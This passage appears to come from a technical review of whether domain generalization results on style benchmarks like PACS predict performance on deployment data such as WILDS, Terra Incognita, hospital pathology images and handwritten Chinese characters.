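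These are adaptation methods, which use unlabelled target images. A standard domain generalization test provides no such images, so FixMatch can't be used in one. Its failure on the hospital data shows that a method can succeed on sketches and still fail on deployment data, but methods that use only source data need to be compared separately.

### Domain generalization methods on WILDS

Koh and colleagues had already tested CORAL, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and Group DRO on the original WILDS datasets, using no target images in training. IRM is meant to learn features for which the same final layer is the best classifier in every source domain. Group DRO concentrates training on the source domain with the highest loss.

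Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included all three methods in the first release of DomainBed. The table shows how many points each method scored above or below ordinary training in the two studies. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different batches of an experiment, labelled by genetic treatment.

| Dataset | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +0.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Office-Home | +1.1 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
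| DomainNet | +0.6 | −5.5 | −7.5 |
| iWildCam | +1.8 | −15.9 | −7.1 |
| Camelyon17 | −10.8 | −6.1 | −1.9 |
| RxRx1 | −1.5 | −21.7 | −6.9 |
| FMoW | −0.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

CORAL beat ordinary training on every style dataset but on only one of the four deployment datasets. On Camelyon17 it trailed by about three times the standard error. Its one gain, on iWildCam, depends on the version of CORAL. The version Sagawa and colleagues used, which aligned labelled with unlabelled cameras, lost 4.3 points there.

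IRM and Group DRO scored below ordinary training on all seven datasets. Failure on the style datasets therefore carried over more reliably than success, possibly because methods can fail for reasons that have little to do with the type of shift. Sener and Koltun's explanation, that a penalty can interfere with learning the classes, would apply to wildlife photos as much as to sketches.

A poor result on style data can still be misleading when the problem is different. CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of online comments, tests whether a classifier detects toxic comments accurately for every demographic group they mention. All the groups appear in training, but some are rare. Group DRO, which is designed for this situation, scored 70.0% on the worst group, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. A developer who relied on PACS would have rejected Group DRO. In the later study, however, ordinary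 training reached 66.6% with the two classes balanced, so much of Group DRO's gain may have come from balancing.

### Wildlife photos in DomainBed

DomainBed gives a better-controlled comparison, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods on both the wildlife photos of Terra Incognita and the style datasets, using the same backbone, code and hyperparameter search.

With settings chosen by accuracy on the source domains, CORAL ranked first of nine methods on PACS but eighth on Terra Incognita. MMD, which also makes features similar across domains, had the highest accuracy on Terra Incognita at 49.3%, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training and 46.4% for CORAL. All nine methods were within 3.2 points of each other, with standard errors of up to 1.4, so the exact order doesn't mean much.

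The table gives the rank correlation between each style dataset and Terra Incognita, calculated from the accuracies of the nine methods in the first release.

| How the settings were chosen | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Oracle selection | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

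When models were selected by training-domain validation, the usual rule, a method's rank on a style dataset gave no useful information about its rank on wildlife photos. Ranks on the style datasets agreed better with each other, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.71. With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the negative correlations with wildlife rank don't mean that success on sketches predicts failure on wildlife.

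The results differed under the other two rules. With cross-validation, CORAL was first on both Terra Incognita and Office-Home. Some of this agreement comes from methods that did poorly on both kinds of data. For example, C-DANN, a variant of DANN that aligns each class separately, was last on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. With oracle selection, the ranking on Terra Incognita closely matched the one on PACS but not the one on DomainNet.

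The disagreement under the usual rule may therefore come partly from unlucky choices of settings rather than from the methods themselves. On the wildlife photos, oracle selection raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 47.2% to 52.7%, a gain of 5.5 points, while the best specialised method gained 2.1 points under the usual rule. A method could suit sketches and wildlife photos equally well and still rank differently on them, because accuracy on familiar cameras is a poor guide to the best settings for new cameras.

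### Rankings by type of shift

Perhaps a method that succeeds on one dataset will succeed on another only if both have the same kind of shift. *OoD-Bench* tests this by running 15 specialised methods and ordinary training on two groups of datasets. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift, in which the test images have features missing from the training images. Colored MNIST, the photo dataset NICO and the celebrity portrait dataset CelebA have mainly correlation shift, in which features seen in training predict different classes in the test images.

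A method gets +1 for each dataset where its accuracy is above the error bar for ordinary training, −1 for each where it is below, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the total score for five of the methods.

| Method | Four datasets with diversity shift | Three datasets with correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 |

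No method had a positive total on both groups. Three had a positive total on the first group and a negative total on the second, two had the reverse, and the rest had no positive total on either. This suggests that a good result on PACS is a poor predictor of how a method will handle misleading correlations.

The totals are a crude measure, however. The error bar for ordinary training on PACS rounds to zero, so SagNet gained a full point for scoring 81.6% instead of 81.5%. On NICO, the error bar was 1.6 percentage points, so a method needed a much larger lead to gain a point.

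Even within the first group, PACS results were a weak predictor of results on the deployment datasets. Across all 16 methods, rankings on PACS had a correlation of 0.36 with rankings on Terra Incognita and −0.21 with rankings on Camelyon17. MMD beat ordinary training on PACS, Office-Home and Camelyon17 but lost by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita, where only RSC did better than ordinary training. MLDG, which simulates domain shifts during training, was another method that failed on both kinds of data, coming last on all four datasets.

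A method's rank can also vary between studies of the same dataset. On Terra Incognita, MMD was the best of the nine methods in DomainBed, 2.1 points above ordinary training, but tied for third from last of the 16 in *OoD-Bench*, which used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and somewhat different training. Since a method's rank can change this much on a single dataset, its rank on PACS can't precisely predict its rank on other datasets.

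### Hospitals and pretrained models

Pretraining seems to have had a larger effect on Camelyon17 than the choice of method. With an ImageNet backbone, ordinary training scored 94.7% in *OoD-Bench*, and all but one of the other methods were within 1.2 points of it. CORAL was 0.5 points behind. In the original WILDS study, where networks started from random weights, ordinary training scored 70.3% and CORAL was 10.8 points behind. The two studies also used different networks and image changes, but pretraining is a likely reason for much of the difference between their results. CORAL's large loss in WILDS may therefore be due more to training from scratch than to differences between hospitals.

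More recently, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, adapted two models pretrained on tissue images, UNI and the image-text model CONCH-v1.5. Their method follows the idea behind MMD by measuring the distance between two sets of features and reducing it during training. It measures this distance separately for each class, so that features of one type of tumour at the first hospital move closer to those of the same type at the second. They update the backbone through a small number of added weights.

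They tested the method on small patches of tissue, using 300 from each hospital. One task was to distinguish two types of lung cancer, and the other was to distinguish two types of kidney cancer. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes. The baseline is a linear classifier trained on the original model's features.

| Task | Model | Original features (%) | With alignment (%) |
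|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, lung | UNI | 78.8 | 84.9 |
| Adaptation, lung | CONCH-v1.5 | 76.2 | 84.3 |
| Adaptation, kidney | UNI | 93.3 | 96.5 |
| Adaptation, kidney | CONCH-v1.5 | 86.0 | 96.9 |
| Domain generalization, lung | UNI | 81.6 | 83.8 |
| Domain generalization, lung | CONCH-v1.5 | 80.5 | 82.5 |

The adaptation results use unlabelled patches from the target hospital. For domain generalization, the researchers trained on four hospitals and tested on hospitals the model had not seen. The gain of about two points is similar to CORAL's gain on Office-Home in the published DomainBed results. Alignment can help at new hospitals, despite the results on Camelyon17.

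The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of alignment, because the adapted models have more trainable weights than the linear classifiers, and Vardi and colleagues don't report fine-tuning without the alignment loss. They did test alignment with the backbone fixed, training only a small added network. For UNI on lung cancer, this gave 83.9% in adaptation, keeping most of the gain, and 82.5% in domain generalization, keeping less than half of the gain.

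The gains from adaptation also depended on the class proportions. The main experiments used equal numbers of each cancer type at every hospital. When 70% of the target patches were of one type, the gains fell from 3.2–10.8 points to 1.7–6.2 points. Real hospitals see different mixtures of patients, so the smaller gains are probably more realistic.

Vardi and colleagues also tested stain normalization, a nearly direct correction of style that recolours the target images to look like those from the source hospital. In adaptation, it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.3 points on kidney cancer but lowered it by 0.6 to 3.9 points on lung cancer. Removing the most visible difference between two hospitals is evidently not enough to make a classifier work equally well at both, and it can even remove useful information.

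### From printed to handwritten characters

Some practical tasks involve a change of style. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization*, trained networks on printed Chinese characters and tested them on scanned handwriting from 720 people. The three source domains are standard fonts, distorted fonts and fonts that imitate handwriting. Training on printed characters is useful because a computer can produce them from font files at almost no cost, while collecting handwriting is expensive.

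Eighteen methods, including ordinary training, were tested on 100 characters, and six of them were also tested on 1,000 characters. IB-ERM penalizes features that carry more information than the task needs.

| Method | 100 characters (%) | 1,000 characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6 | 63.7 |
| IB-ERM | 77.3 | 71.7 |
| SagNet | 74.1 | 67.7 |
| CORAL | 71.6 | 59.7 |
| RSC | 70.9 | 63.0 |
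| ANDMask | 69.5 | 61.0 |
| DANN | 38.5 | Not tested |

Several methods gained far more here than on PACS or DomainNet. CORAL beat ordinary training by 11 points on 100 characters, compared with less than one point on either style dataset. But on 1,000 characters it was 4 points behind. Adding classes can therefore change a method's rank even when the shift stays the same, as Peng and colleagues also found on DomainNet.

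The choice of source domains also affected the ranking. Zhang and colleagues trained on each pair of printed domains and found that one method could outperform another with one pair but do worse than it with a different pair. In a similar test on DomainNet, with sketches as the target, the ranking was mostly stable. Adding a third printed source domain improved every method when its fonts imitated handwriting, but made some methods worse when its fonts looked very different from handwriting.

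Simply converting every image to pure black and white helped more than any of the specialised methods. In the original grey images, handwritten strokes were uneven in darkness, whereas printed strokes were uniform. Ordinary training scored only 16.4% on these images, but 60.6% after the conversion. None of the specialised methods tested on the grey images overcame the problem. Someone who knew how scanned handwriting differs from print could find this solution without any ranking from PACS.

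### Which tests predict accuracy on new data?

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest study of what carries over, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on data that included PACS, DomainNet, Terra Incognita and parts of WILDS. They trained each network on one dataset or domain and tested it on others with the same classes, which gave 172 pairs of training and test data. The networks differed in architecture, image augmentation and the number of layers updated, but the study did not compare domain generalization methods such as CORAL.

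Plots of accuracy on new images from the training domain against accuracy on the other domain showed four patterns. For some pairs of domains, the two accuracies rose together. For others, networks with almost the same accuracy on the training domain had very different accuracies on the other one, and the networks' ranking seemed largely random from one pair to the next. In a third group, every network failed on the other domain, and in the fourth, there was no clear relationship between the two accuracies.

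Higher accuracy on the training domain never systematically led to lower accuracy elsewhere. Training-domain accuracy was also the best predictor of accuracy under a shift among the measures available from a single dataset. Testing on deliberately corrupted images, a popular measure of robustness, added little information once accuracy on clean images was known. Wenzel and colleagues likewise learned little more about the fine-tuned networks from tests on shifted versions of ImageNet than from ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

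Some findings reversed between two deployment datasets. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a strong positive correlation with accuracy on new domains in Terra Incognita but a strong negative one in FMoW. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that no single method seemed best for every shift and that researchers need to test robustness methods in many settings.

The choice of architecture made a fairly large difference on average. The error rate on shifted data was 36.4% for DeiT, a transformer, 40.6% for ResNet-50 and 44.3% for DenseNet-169. The 4.2-point gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is larger than the average gain of any specialised method in DomainBed. The networks also differed in their pretraining, so architecture may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who downloads a pretrained network gets the architecture and the pretraining together.

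The most reliable predictor was accuracy on other shifted data from the same task. For example, to predict how a network trained on photos would do on sketches, Wenzel and colleagues averaged its accuracy on the remaining styles. This supports using the other PACS domains to choose a model for a new style. Similarly, to choose a model for a new hospital, a developer can keep labelled data from one or more existing hospitals out of training and compare models on that data. This requires no new labels if the developer already has labelled data from several hospitals, but it leaves fewer hospitals to train on.
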